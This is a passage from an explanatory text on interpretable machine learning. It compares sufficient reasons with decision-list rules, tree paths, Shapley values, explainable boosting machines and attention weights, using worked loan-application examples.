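Faster search yields smaller models, but the CORELS example shows that the rule that fires in a small model can still be a poor explanation of the decision. We can compare that rule with a sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the output.

In the original loan list, the rule that fires for Ana mentions her debt, which is her only sufficient reason. This depends on the earlier rules. If the lender adds "If savings exceed a year's income, accept" at the top, the same rule still fires for Ana, but her debt no longer guarantees a refusal. Her sufficient reason now contains both her debt and the fact that her savings don't exceed a year's income, so a reader who looks only at the fired rule misses part of it.

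The fired rule can also be sufficient and still hide another reason. Take a different list:

1. If there are three or more late payments and debt is above 40%, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if savings are at least a month's income, accept.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

Suppose Ben has almost no savings. The first rule refuses him for his late payments and his debt, and those two values guarantee a refusal. His lack of savings also guarantees one, because the second rule could not accept him even if the first didn't apply. To get the loan, he must save more and also fix either his debt or his late payments, but the rule that fired doesn't mention savings. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an abstract example with the same structure and call the second reason "less trivial" to see.

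As lists grow, it gets harder to see which of Ben's values guarantee his refusal. To check that a set of his values does, we have to show that no applicant who shares those values is accepted. In a tree, we can do this in one pass by checking that every path ending in acceptance contains a condthat contradicts one of the chosen values. To find a sufficient reason, we start with all of his values, drop them one at a time, and put a value back whenever the guarantee fails without it.

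In a list, an applicant reaches an accepting rule only by escaping every refusing rule above it. A rule with three conditions can fail in three ways, so ten such rules allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and a value that escapes one rule may trigger another. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that this is as hard as a famous family of logic puzzles. Take the puzzle "A or B must be true, and C must be true if A is". We can turn it into a list by refusing each way of breaking it:

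1. If A and B are both false, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if A is true and C is false, refuse.
3. Otherwise, accept.

The list accepts somebody exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to tell whether a given list accepts anybody would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. A related argument shows that no algorithm can find a sufficient reason for every list in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the list's size) unless P = NP, which is an open question. These problems are no easier for unordered sets.

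This result concerns the worst case, and software copes well with lists learned in practice. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 lists of 6 to 2,055 rules each on 72 datasets. Using a logic solver, they found every sufficient reason for every case in less than half an hour per list on a laptop. They excluded learners that produce sparse lists, partly because those lists had only a couple of rules and offered little to study. The difficulty is therefore serious for someone reading a long list without software, but slight for a list as short as the lender's.

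### Overlap and redundancy in learned models

Siala and colleagues worked out when a person can read a sufficient reason directly from a rule set. If the fired rule can't conflict with any other rule, its conditions guarantee the output. They form a sufficient reason if, in addition, none of them is redundant and the default has a different output, since otherwise the default might give the same answer without the rule. Siala and colleagues then tested whether widely used software produces models that meet these requirements.

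A condition is locally redundant if the rest of its rule implies it. For example, a tree that tests for debt above 20% and later for debt above 40% produces paths with both conditions, which a reader can easily merge. Global redundancy is harder to spot. A condition is globally redundant if deleting it would extend the rule only to cases that other rules with the same output already cover. "Fewer than three late payments" on Ana's path is globally redundant because deleting it would add only applicants with high debt and three or more late payments, whom the tree already refuses. One of the five conditions in the loan tree's three paths is therefore redundant.

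Siala and colleagues trained greedy trees with the scikit-learn library and optimal trees with software from the company Interpretable AI. They used public datasets and allowed one hour to analyse each model. The percentages in the table are averages over the models that had at least one such condition.

| Trees | Analysed to the end | Globally redundant conditions | Locally redundant conditions |
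|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, classification | 175 of 196 | in 175 trees, 33% of conditions | in 123 trees, 7% |
| Optimal, classification | 177 of 177 | in 135 trees, 10% of conditions | in 82 trees, 3% |
| Greedy, regression | 20 of 28 | in no trees | in 20 trees, 18% |
| Optimal, regression | 28 of 28 | in 2 trees, close to 0% | in 25 trees, 15% |

Every greedy classification tree whose analysis finished had globally redundant conditions, which made up a third of all conditions on average. Optimal trees had much less redundancy, though about three quarters of them still had some. Part of the difference may come from size, since the optimal classification trees had 17 paths on average and the greedy ones 35. Regression trees, which predict numbers, almost never have global redundancy because two of their paths rarely predict exactly the same number. Classification trees with fewer possible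 outputs tended to have more of it, which is a concern for decisions with only two outcomes, such as accepting or refusing a loan.

Rule sets had the opposite problem. Siala and colleagues trained them with two other tools, Orange and Boomer, and found few redundant conditions in either. But many pairs of rules with different predictions could fire on the same input. This was true of about 50% of such pairs in Orange's rule sets and 99% in Boomer's.

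Boomer's figure is unsurprising because its method, boosting, combines the contributions of many overlapping rules, so no single fired rule was meant to decide a case. Orange's figure is more worrying for anyone who treats the fired rule as the explanation. However, it counts possible conflicts, however rare. The check excluded contradictory inputs, such as a length of 17 that is also above 30, but not all combinations that never occur in practice. Short rules also overlap easily. For example, "if debt is above 40%, refuse" and "if savings are above a year's income, accept" can both fire on the same case because they test different features.

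Trees avoid such conflicts by adding conditions. Ana's path includes the test on late payments because it separates her rule from Ben's, and many redundant conditions in larger trees serve the same purpose. A designer can choose between short rules that may contradict each other and longer paths that can't, but the rule that fired may not be a sufficient reason in either case.

Siala and colleagues also tested Anchor, a post hoc method that explains each output of a black box with a rule that is supposed to be sufficient for that output. They generated rules for four kinds of model on three datasets. Between 0.25% and 9.4% of the pairs of rules with different predictions could both apply to the same input, so the problem also affects post hoc rules, though much less often.

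Better training can't remove all the redundancy from trees. In the loan policy, a tree with debt at the root gives Ana the path "debt above 40%", which is exactly her sufficient reason. But an applicant with four late payments and debt of 30% gets a path that begins "debt of 40% or less". Whichever feature the root tests, an applicant refused only because of the other feature will have a redundant condition in their path.

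If the lender refused anyone with at least one of ten problems, a tree would have to test for them in some order. An applicant with only the last problem would get a path of ten conditions, although that problem alone was enough for refusal. Izza and colleagues prove that paths can be longer than sufficient reasons by any amount, even in the smallest possible tree, and that only a very restricted class of policies avoids redundancy. They also found redundant paths in example trees from textbooks.

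### What a redundant path still tells a reader

Defenders of trees can reply that a redundant path still accurately describes the computation. Babbar and colleagues argue that simple trees show the model's whole reasoning process and so directly allow faithful interpretations.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev assume that the person making the decision generally has no interest in a model's internal details and wants the smallest set of features that settles the output. That is reasonable for Ana, and also for a doctor, since Izza and colleagues warn that unnecessary conditions might distract a doctor from the crucial symptoms. It is less reasonable for an auditor. Suppose the root of a tree tests nationality, and the tree then refuses citizens with debt above 40% and foreigners with debt above 30%. Ana, a citizen with debt of 45%, would be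 refused either way, so her sufficient reason is her debt alone. Her path also includes her nationality, so the auditor can see from it that the lender treats foreigners differently.

However, if a letter gives the path as the reason for a refusal, applicants are likely to assume that every condition counted against them. Izza and colleagues show how to remove the redundant conditions from a decision tree's path in polynomial time, and in their experiments this took negligible time. A lender could send Ana the shortened version and keep the full path for its auditors. Babbar and colleagues themselves cite this work as a way to get short individual explanations from sparse trees, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

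### Different trees from nearly the same data

A slightly different dataset might have produced a different tree, and shortening a path does not fix this weakness. In the 100 loan decisions, the debt test reduced impurity by 0.344, only slightly more than the 0.325 for savings. Two of the accepted applicants had less than a month's income in savings. If the sample had instead contained two accepted applicants with at least a month's income in savings, and everything else had stayed the same, the low-savings group would have contained only the 27 refusals. The weighted impurity of the savings test would then have fallen from 0.095 to 0.058, below the 0.076 for debt, and savings would have become the root.

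With a few more tests to catch the last three refusals, the new tree would also reproduce all 100 decisions in its training data. But Ana, who has little saved, would now get the path "savings below a month's income" instead of "debt above 40%", though each path is faithful to its own tree. The new tree also refuses new applicants with low savings, low debt and no late payments, whom the old tree accepts.

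Optimal search can also return a different tree after a small change in the data. At λ = 0.05, the best tree for the original data tests only debt and scores 0.14, while a tree that tests only savings scores 0.15. After we replace the two applicants, the savings tree improves to 0.13 and becomes the best. GOSDT can prove that each tree is optimal for its own dataset, but that proof doesn't show whether the same tree would be optimal for the other dataset.

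Near-ties like this seem to be common in real data. Babbar and colleagues built a version of SPLIT that collects trees whose scores are close to the best. It found at least 528 different trees that scored within 0.01 of the optimum on a dataset of home-equity credit applications, and at least 27 on a much-studied set of criminal records. With so many near-ties, a few different cases could easily change which tree scores best, though these counts don't measure how often that happens.

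One response is to measure how much each feature matters across all the near-optimal trees instead of in a single one. An existing method does this by resampling the data several times and collecting the near-optimal trees each time. With ten resamplings of the home-equity data, the new version of SPLIT cut the time to collect the trees from about 93 minutes to under 6, and gave almost the same importance scores. These scores help a researcher who wants to know whether debt matters more than savings, but they don't settle what to tell Ana, because the lender has to use one tree. The lender could at least check how many of the other near-optimal trees also lead to a refusal, and handle her case more carefully if many of them don't.

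## Tree ensembles and the attributions used to explain them

Tree ensembles use the instability of single trees to grow many different ones, then combine their outputs, so a mistake that only a few trees make has little effect on the result. But nobody can read the combined model, so people usually explain it with attribution scores calculated afterwards.

### From one tree to hundreds

A random forest grows each tree from a different random sample. From 100 of the lender's past decisions, the algorithm draws 100 with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37 don't appear at all. It then grows a deep tree on this sample, considering only a few randomly chosen features at each node. If debt isn't among them, the node may split on savings instead. The forest's prediction is the vote or average of a few hundred such trees. The random choice of features matters because trees that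 all split on debt first would make similar mistakes, and averaging would remove few of them.

Gradient boosting grows its trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Suppose that 20% of applicants have three or more late payments and 30% have debt above 40% of income, independently of each other. The lender then accepts 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of applicants and refuses 44%. Boosting starts by predicting 0.44 for everyone. Ana's refusal counts as 1, so the error for her is 0.56. A tree that splits once, on debt, finds an average error of 0.56 among people with high debt and −0.24 among the rest. The algorithm adds only a fraction of each correction, say a tenth, which raises Ana's prediction to 0.496. The next tree fits the errors that remain, and this continues for hundreds of rounds. (For yes/no outputs, the software normally adds up log-odds instead of probabilities,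 but the steps are the same.)

Each of these trees may be easy to read, but as Siala and colleagues point out, a case matches one rule in every tree, and rules from different trees can conflict. In a forest of 500 trees with ten levels each, Ana's explanation would consist of 500 paths with up to 5,000 conditions, and some of the paths might end in acceptance. A path in a boosted model has no meaning on its own, because its leaf holds a correction to all the earlier trees. Merging the trees into one doesn't help either, because merging just 20 trees with eight leaves each could require a tree with 8²⁰ leaves, about a billion billion.

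An ensemble's decisions still have sufficient reasons, but they are hard to compute. Researchers have to translate the ensemble into logic and give it to a solver. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) outlines this approach. Most users rely on importance scores and attributions instead.

### Importance across the whole model

Impurity importance takes the least computation of these scores, adding almost nothing to the work of training. For each feature, we add up the impurity reductions from all the splits on it, weighting each by the share of cases that reach the split, and average the totals over the trees. In the earlier tree for the 100 loan decisions, the split on debt reduced impurity by 0.344 and the later split on late payments removed the remaining 0.076. Debt therefore gets 82% of the importance and late payments 18%.

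This score favours features with many distinct values, because they offer more possible splits and so more chances that one will separate the classes by luck. Suppose a small node has one refusal and three acceptances, and we give each applicant a random number. Half the time, the refused applicant has the highest or lowest number, so a single threshold separates the refusal perfectly. If we toss a coin for each applicant instead, this happens only one time in eight. Neither feature carries any information, but the random number will receive more importance. Deep trees have many such small nodes, and the score is calculated on the same data that the trees were fitted to, so it counts these chance separations as real improvements.

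Permutation importance avoids this problem if we measure it on new cases. We shuffle only one feature's values among the applicants and measure how much accuracy falls. Shuffling debt under the lender's policy changes whether a person's debt counts as high for 42% of applicants. This matters only for the 80% with fewer than three late payments, so accuracy falls by 34 percentage points. Shuffling late payments lowers accuracy by 22 points. Shuffling a feature made of random numbers would leave accuracy about the same, because the feature doesn't help predict new cases even if the model relies on it.

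Correlated features also distort the scores from shuffling. Shuffling debt creates applicants with heavy debts and large savings, a combination that is rare in the training data. And if a forest uses debt and savings interchangeably, shuffling either one barely reduces its performance because the other still carries the information, so both may look unimportant. Neither score explains an individual decision. Ana learns that debt affects the model's predictions more than late payments do across the lender's applicants, which may or may not be true in her case.

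### Shapley values for one decision

Shapley values do apply to individual decisions. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model, the members are features, and a function v(S) gives the model's average output when we know only the features in S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

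where n is the number of features. The factor in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the formula averages the effect of revealing i over every order.

We can learn the values of two features in only two orders. Before we know anything about Ana, her expected refusal rate is 0.44. If we learn only that she has fewer than three late payments, it falls to 0.30, the share of such people with high debt. Once we also learn that her debt is high, it rises to 1.

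| Order | Expected refusal rate | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, then late payments | 0.44 → 1 → 1 | +0.56 | 0 |
| Late payments, then debt | 0.44 → 0.30 → 1 | +0.70 | −0.14 |
| Average | | +0.63 | −0.07 |

The two values add up to 0.56, the difference between Ana's output and the average. For Ben, whichever problem we reveal first accounts for the whole 0.56, so each gets 0.28.

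Ana's attribution of −0.07 for late payments is odd, because that feature is not in her sufficient reason. The number describes what an observer would expect. An observer who knew only her good payment record would have thought a refusal less likely, but that doesn't show that the record helped her.

Ana's value for late payments also depends on the other applicants. If half of them, rather than a fifth, had three or more late payments, the average refusal rate would be 0.65 and her value would be −0.175, even though neither she nor the policy had changed. A lender that uses attributions as the reasons in a refusal letter must therefore decide which population to compare the applicant with.

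### Breaking or keeping the correlations

When features are correlated, "the model's average output when we know only some features" has more than one meaning. Suppose a different lender looks only at debt. Of its 100 applicants, 30 have high debt, 30 have low savings (less than a month's income), and 27 have both. Ana has both, but we know only that her savings are low.

Filling in her debt at random from all 100 applicants breaks the correlation and gives an expected refusal rate of 0.30, while filling it in from the 30 people with low savings keeps the correlation and gives 0.90.

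| | Debt | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation broken | 0.70 | 0 |
| Correlation kept | 0.40 | 0.30 |

This lender's model never uses savings, so only the top row is faithful to it. However, the top row relies on the model's output for unusual combinations, such as heavy debt with large savings. The bottom row stays closer to real applicants and correctly shows that low savings predict a refusal, but a reader could easily think that Ana should save more.

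Another option is to use causal knowledge, which Bucur (2025) recommends where it is available. For instance, if heavy debts use up people's savings, a change in debt should also change savings, but not the other way round.

### How TreeSHAP computes the values

The formula needs v(S) for every set of features, and 30 features form about a billion sets. For general models, SHAP usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample of these sets. For tree models, its TreeSHAP algorithm uses the tree structure to avoid evaluating each set separately.

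To estimate v(S) in the original version, we send the case down from the root. At a node that tests a feature in S, we follow the branch that matches the case. At any other node, we follow both branches and weight each by the share of training cases that took it. The weighted average of the leaves is v(S). A leaf's contribution depends only on the features tested along its path, so TreeSHAP can handle all the sets in one pass by keeping running totals for sets of each size on the way down. This takes time proportional to L × D² for a tree with L leaves and depth D. Shapley values add when trees are summed, so TreeSHAP treats each tree separately and adds up the results.

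The shortcut can give different attributions for two trees that make identical decisions. For example, the original policy might be applied to 100 applicants among whom high debt and late payments tend to go together: 15 have both problems, 15 have only high debt, 5 have only late payments and 65 have neither. If the tree tests late payments first, the people who pass arrive at a node where 15 of 80 training cases had high debt, so v(late payments) for Ana is 0.19. If the tree tests debt first, the algorithm follows both branches from the root and gets 0.30. Ana's value for late payments is −0.08 in the first tree and −0.025 in the second.

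Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, note that other researchers have shown the original algorithm to be unsound for computing exact values. A newer version combines Ana's values with those of a sample of real applicants and averages the results. It breaks the correlations and gives −0.025 for both trees.

*We need to explain our explanations* reports that different implementations of an attribution method can give significantly different values for the same model and case. Users may not know which version their software runs. The paper proposes a standard card for recording such choices.

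Explanation methods may often disagree only mildly in practice. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* reports that permutation importance, effect plots and SHAP usually gave a fairly coherent picture of a model, though it calls its examples anecdotal.

Huang and Marques-Silva found much worse agreement when they compared SHAP's estimates with exact values on small yes/no models. SHAP ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.5% of inputs. They calculated the exact values assuming that all inputs were equally common, so some of the gap may depend on the data SHAP sampled from. Model owners can also manipulate post hoc attributions.

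### Whether exact values can mislead

Even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly, a deeper problem that better estimates would not fix. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason for the decision. Ana's late payments are irrelevant but have a Shapley value of −0.07. Debt still ranks far above them here, but in other cases an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one.

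Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two features, which we can rescale into interest rates. A bank charges existing customers 5%. New customers pay 6% if they rent their home and 2% if they own it. All four combinations are equally common, so the average rate is 4.5%. Consider an existing customer who rents and pays 5%:

- Knowing only that she is an existing customer raises the expected rate from 4.5% to 5%. If we already know that she rents, it lowers the expected rate from 5.5% to 5%. The two effects cancel, so her customer status gets a Shapley value of 0.
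- Knowing only that she rents raises the expected rate from 4.5% to 5.5%. If we already know that she is an existing customer, it changes nothing. Renting therefore gets +0.5.

Her status alone guarantees the 5% rate, and renting makes no difference to any existing customer, but the Shapley values suggest the opposite.

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features to see how often Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. This happened for at least one input in about 62% of the functions, but in only about 10% of all function-input pairs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features.

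Most of those functions are unlike anything people would use, so Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, also examined two published decision trees. By their standard, the ranking was wrong for 151 of 768 possible inputs to a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 82 of 486 inputs to a textbook tree for judging whether fruit is ripe. For one meningitis input, the patient's age and either the area they lived in or the absence of vomiting were enough to guarantee the output. The absence of petechiae (small spots on the skin) was irrelevant but got a value of −0.14, while area and vomiting got 0.04 each. As in Ana's case, a sign pointing the other way got a sizeable score although it couldn't have changed the result. These counts treat every possible input as equally likely, although some are more common than others among real patients, and both models are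 single trees instead of ensembles.

Defenders can answer that Shapley values are meant to divide up the difference between one output and the average, not to identify sufficient reasons. They divide it correctly in every example above. One of their axioms requires that a feature which contributes nothing get zero, but *Shapley Revisited* (2025) states this axiom only for features that never change v, whatever else we know. Ana's record changes v from 0.44 to 0.30, so the axiom doesn't apply to it.

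Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply. They say they would be mystified if anyone found a meaning for the values that did not mislead decision-makers, since a decisive feature can get zero and an irrelevant one the largest score. They also prove that a smallest set of changes that reverses a decision never includes an irrelevant feature. They quote an early paper on Shapley explanations, which said that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get zero. That is false if "influence" has its everyday meaning.

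The critics are right that someone who sees "late payments: −0.07" will probably think the record affected the decision, and someone who wants to know what to change should not use a Shapley ranking to find out. But the counterexamples don't show that Shapley values misdescribe how an output differs from the average, which may be what an analyst wants to know when comparing groups of customers. Sheh's *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation* similarly advises matching the technique to the purpose of the explanation. Shapley values may also be unsuitable for choosing which features to keep in a model, since Fryer (2021) uses toy examples to show that the axioms can work against that purpose.

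The critics have since made a narrower claim. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the choice of v rather than to Shapley's formula, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) also emphasizes that different choices of v give different values. Létoffé and colleagues describe a replacement in which v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. With this v, an irrelevant feature always gets a score of 0. Ana's debt gets 1 and her late payments get 0, while Ben's two problems get 1/2 each.

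This version has its own weakness, which is that it ignores how common each feature value is. Suppose the lender accepts anyone with savings above a year's income, and only one applicant in 10,000 has that much. Ana's sufficient reason now contains both her debt and her lack of such savings, so each gets a score of one half. The usual Shapley value for savings would be close to zero, which seems to describe better what normally decides a loan. The new scores are also never negative, so they can't show which features counted towards acceptance.

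Létoffé and colleagues measured the overlap between the top five features under the two kinds of score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 50 inputs from each of several tabular datasets. For boosted trees, the average overlap was between 0.05 and 0.43, depending on the dataset and on whether the ranking accounted for signs. For single decision trees it was between 0.69 and 0.84, but those datasets had only a few features, which left little room for disagreement. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the single trees. The low overlap for boosted trees shows that the choice of v can matter a great deal for an ensemble, but not which ranking is better, since the comparison was with their own alternative.

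### Boosted trees that people can plot

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) avoids much of this dispute by limiting each tree to one feature, or two in a later stage. The model's score is then a sum:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + a few terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For a yes/no decision, the score is in log-odds, where 0 means an even chance of refusal and +5 means about 99.3%.

Training starts by dividing each feature's range into small intervals. The algorithm then works through the features one at a time. It fits a tiny tree to the model's current errors using only debt and adds a very small fraction of the result to the model. It does the same with late payments, then with savings, and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times. Because all the trees for debt depend on debt alone, the algorithm can add them up into one table with a number for each interval. It does this for every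 feature and can then discard the trees. The software usually repeats the process on several samples of the data, averages the tables, and uses the variation between them to draw error bars.

A plot of such a table is therefore the model itself, not an approximation of it. Anyone with the plots can calculate the exact output for a new applicant by reading off one height per feature and adding them up. For the lender's policy, with the two problems independent again, the plots might show these heights:

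| Feature | Problem present | Problem absent |
|---|---|---|
| Debt above 40% | +7 | −3 |
| Three or more late payments | +8 | −2 |

With a constant of 0, Ana scores 7 − 2 = +5 and the model rejects her application. Ben scores +15. An applicant with neither problem scores −5 and gets the loan. The debt curve has a step at 40%, so Ana can see how far she must reduce her debt, which she could not learn from a single attribution.

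Ana's good record also counts in her favour here, contributing −2. Her two heights are exactly her Shapley values if we measure the output in log-odds and break any correlations between the features. In a sum, revealing a feature has the same effect in every order, so averaging over the orders changes nothing. But the heights are still not a sufficient reason. With three late payments, Ana would score +15 instead of +5, and the model would refuse her either way.

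Correlated features make the curves harder to interpret. If heavy debt and low savings nearly always occur together, the data can't show which one matters, and a model that divides the effect between them is about as accurate as one that uses debt alone. Training in small turns tends to divide the effect, so the debt curve has a smaller step than the lender's rule would suggest, and the savings curve has a step that isn't in the rule. Both curves are faithful to the EBM, whose score would fall if Ana saved more and her debt stayed the same. But they are a poor guide to the lender's policy or to what would happen in the world. In a well-known model of pneumonia deaths, for example, asthma appeared to lower the risk.

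An EBM needs its two-feature terms to capture interactions. The earlier lender refuses anyone whose loan and income are in different currencies, so both single-feature curves would be flat, and an EBM without pairs would do no better than guessing. To find useful pairs, the algorithm checks which ones would best reduce the errors left by the single-feature curves, then trains small trees on the pairs it selects. For this lender, the result is a map with four cells, two for refusal and two for acceptance.

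Once a feature appears in a pair, its own curve doesn't show its whole effect, so a reader has to look at the curve and every map that includes the feature. A model with 30 features and ten pairs has 40 plots. The division between curve and map is partly arbitrary. For example, adding 1 to the debt curve for everyone with high debt and subtracting 1 from every high-debt cell of the debt-and-savings map leaves every output unchanged. A common convention moves as much as possible into the single-feature curves, so that the maps show only what the curves can't.

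## How attention produces its weights and what the weights leave out

A reader can calculate an explainable boosting machine's output from its plots alone. Attention weights are only one part of a network's calculation, so a reader can know all of them exactly and still not know which inputs mattered.

### From scores to an output

Besides the inputs' vectors, an attention layer has a query, a vector that represents what the network needs at that point. In translation, the query changes with every word the network produces. In a classifier, it can be a fixed vector learned in training. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, describe a general calculation with four steps:

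1. Compare the query with each input to get a score eᵢ.
2. Turn the scores into weights with the softmax function: aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)).
3. Multiply each input's vector by its weight and add up the results: c = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ.
4. Calculate the output from c, for instance as w · c + b, where w and b are learned.

The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one.

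There are two common ways to calculate the score. The additive form passes the query q and a vector kᵢ for the input, called its key, through a small neural network:

eᵢ = u · tanh(W₁q + W₂kᵢ + b)

The query-key form, which transformers use (the type of network behind current language models), multiplies the two vectors directly:

eᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

Here d is the number of entries in each vector. The product is large when the query and the key point in similar directions, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have many entries.

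A transformer multiplies each input by one learned matrix to get its key and by another to get its value, the vector vᵢ. The key affects only the weight that vᵢ gets in the sum, and the value has no effect on that weight. An input can therefore have a key that closely matches the query and a value that adds almost nothing to the sum.

### A large weight with a small contribution

Suppose a one-layer network scores how negative a three-word review is. The "push" in the table is w · vᵢ, the amount a word would add to the output if it had all the weight.

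| Word | Score | Weight | Push | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 1.95 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| waste | 0.69 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| funny | 0 | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The output is 0.57 (taking b as 0), and almost all of it comes from "waste". A heatmap of the weights would shade "film" most heavily, although that word contributes least. It also would not show that "funny" counted against the verdict, because attention weights are never negative. The weights directly indicate the relative importance of the vectors, as Brauwers and Frasincar say they do, only if the vectors have similar effects on the output.

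Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, give a version of the last column for layers whose output is a vector o:

contribution of input i = aᵢ × (length of vᵢ / length of o) × cos(o, vᵢ)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions sum to one. In one set of removal tests on language models, raw attention weights were the worst of four measures of importance.

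However, removing "film" changes the output a lot, even though the word contributes little to it. If we remove "film" and rescale the other weights to sum to one, the weight on "waste" rises from 0.20 to 0.67 and the output rises from 0.57 to 1.67. Removing "waste" instead changes the output by only 0.61, and removing "funny" changes it by 0.17, so the weights rank the words correctly by this test. But "film" matters here because it takes weight away from the other words, and removing it would still bring the output to 1.67 if its vector were zero. A reader who sees "film" shaded probably won't realize this.

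### Vectors that already contain other inputs

In the example, each vector came from a single word, but in most networks earlier layers have already mixed information between positions. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running vector, so its vector at the tenth word may contain information from all of the first ten. One that also reads backwards can put information from the whole text into every vector. In a transformer, each attention layer replaces the vector at a position with one that depends on several others.

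Suppose an earlier layer builds the vector at the position of "film" from 30% of the vector for "film" and 70% of the vector for "waste". If the next layer gives that position a weight of 0.70, it passes on 0.49 of the "waste" vector and only 0.21 of the "film" vector. The heatmap still shades "film", because it shows the weight on each position and not the mix of vectors there. Real layers also transform the vectors non-linearly, so an exact split like this usually doesn't exist.

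Both gaps are widely known, and researchers have designed several networks to avoid them, at least in part. In each, some quantities are exact parts of the calculation and others are only suggestive.

### Patient visits

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed *RETAIN* to predict heart failure from patients' records, which are series of visits, each represented by a set of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. They argued that ordinary attention over a recurrent network is hard to interpret because the recurrence mixes the visits. RETAIN therefore builds each visit's vector by adding up one learned vector for each code, and uses recurrent networks only to calculate the weights.

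There are two sets of weights. A single number αⱼ scales the whole of visit j, and a vector βⱼ scales each entry of that visit's vector separately. Two recurrent networks produce them, reading from the latest visit back to the earliest. Choi and colleagues explain that α alone shows which visit was influential but not why, since every code in a visit shares the same α. The contribution of a code with vector z is

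contribution = αⱼ × w · (βⱼ ⊙ z)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. For example, suppose a code for heart valve disease has the vector (2, 1), β is (0.5, −0.5), w is (2, 1) and α is 0.6. Multiplying β by the code's vector gives (1, −0.5), multiplying that by w gives 1.5, and the contribution is 0.9.

These contributions and a constant add up exactly to the patient's predicted log-odds of heart failure. But the formula holds α and β fixed, while RETAIN's recurrent networks calculate both from the codes, mixing information from different codes in the weights rather than in the vectors. Deleting a code therefore removes its contribution and can also change the weights on other codes.

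For example, Choi and colleagues added two drugs that treat an irregular heartbeat to the record of a patient with heart disease. The drugs made negative contributions to the predicted risk, and the positive contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat in the last visit shrank. The predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. A doctor who saw only the drugs' own contributions would miss part of their effect on the prediction.

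This patient was also the paper's only check of the explanations. Codes for skin problems contributed little, as one would expect, which shows that the explanation is plausible. Reversing the order of the visits lowered the predicted risk to 9.0%, which shows that the model uses the order of events. But one patient isn't enough to show whether the contributions generally predict what the model will do.

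### Tables

TabNet (Arık and Pfister, 2019), a model designed for tabular data, works in a series of steps. At each step it calculates a mask, a set of weights that sum to one across the features. It multiplies the features by the mask and passes the result through several layers. Part of the result contributes to the output, and part helps determine the next mask. TabNet produces the masks with sparsemax, a function that resembles softmax but can return exact zeros.

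A zero in the mask fully removes a feature's value at that step, since the mask multiplies the value by zero. The feature can still affect the decision, because the network calculates the first mask from the whole row, so Arık and Pfister's conclusion that the feature should make no contribution does not follow. Suppose a TabNet model of loan decisions puts all its weight on debt for citizens and all of it on savings for foreigners. It would refuse an applicant with heavy debts and large savings as a citizen and accept the same applicant as a foreigner, yet the mask on nationality would be zero in both cases. A decision tree that used nationality this way would include it in the path to the decision.

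To get one importance score per feature, Arık and Pfister average the steps' masks, weighting each mask by the size of that step's output. They offer this as a simple proposal, and the scores are only suggestive, because the size is the sum of the output's positive entries before the final layer multiplies them by learned weights, which can be negative. If the first step outputs (2, 2), the second outputs (1, 0) and the final weights are 1 and −1, the first step adds 2 − 2 = 0 to the result and the second adds 1. But the sizes are 4 and 1, so the first step's features get 80% of the importance.

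Arık and Pfister tested the masks on artificial data where they knew which features determined the correct answer. In one dataset, the eleventh feature determined which of two groups of features mattered. The masks gave weight to that feature and almost none to any others outside the two groups. This is good evidence, but the masks in the paper came from models trained on 10 million cases, because these were sharper than masks from the 10,000 cases used in the accuracy comparison. On a dataset of mushrooms, the masks gave smell 43% of the importance, while several post hoc methods gave it less than 30%. Smell alone is enough to tell whether a mushroom is edible in over 98.5% of cases, but this doesn't show that the model relied on it, because a model could rely on other features that carry the same information.

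Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *InterpreTabNet* that TabNet's masks on census data were spread over many features and overlapped from step to step. Their version penalises overlap so that each step selects a few distinct features, which makes the masks easier to read. They then use the language model GPT-4 to describe what the masks might mean. They also describe intrinsically interpretable models, in which they include TabNet to some degree, as faithful by definition. The nationality example is a reason to doubt this, and a sparser mask would not fix the problem it shows. GPT-4's description adds another risk, because it draws on general knowledge of the subject and so could give a plausible explanation that has little to do with the network.

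### Time series

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that forecasts quantities such as electricity use or shop sales. The model has one set of weights for variables and another for points in time.

At each time step, a small network processes each variable separately, and the model adds up the resulting vectors using softmax weights. At this point, each vector contains information from only its own variable. Each weight multiplies its variable's vector, but as with "film", that vector may have little effect on the forecast.

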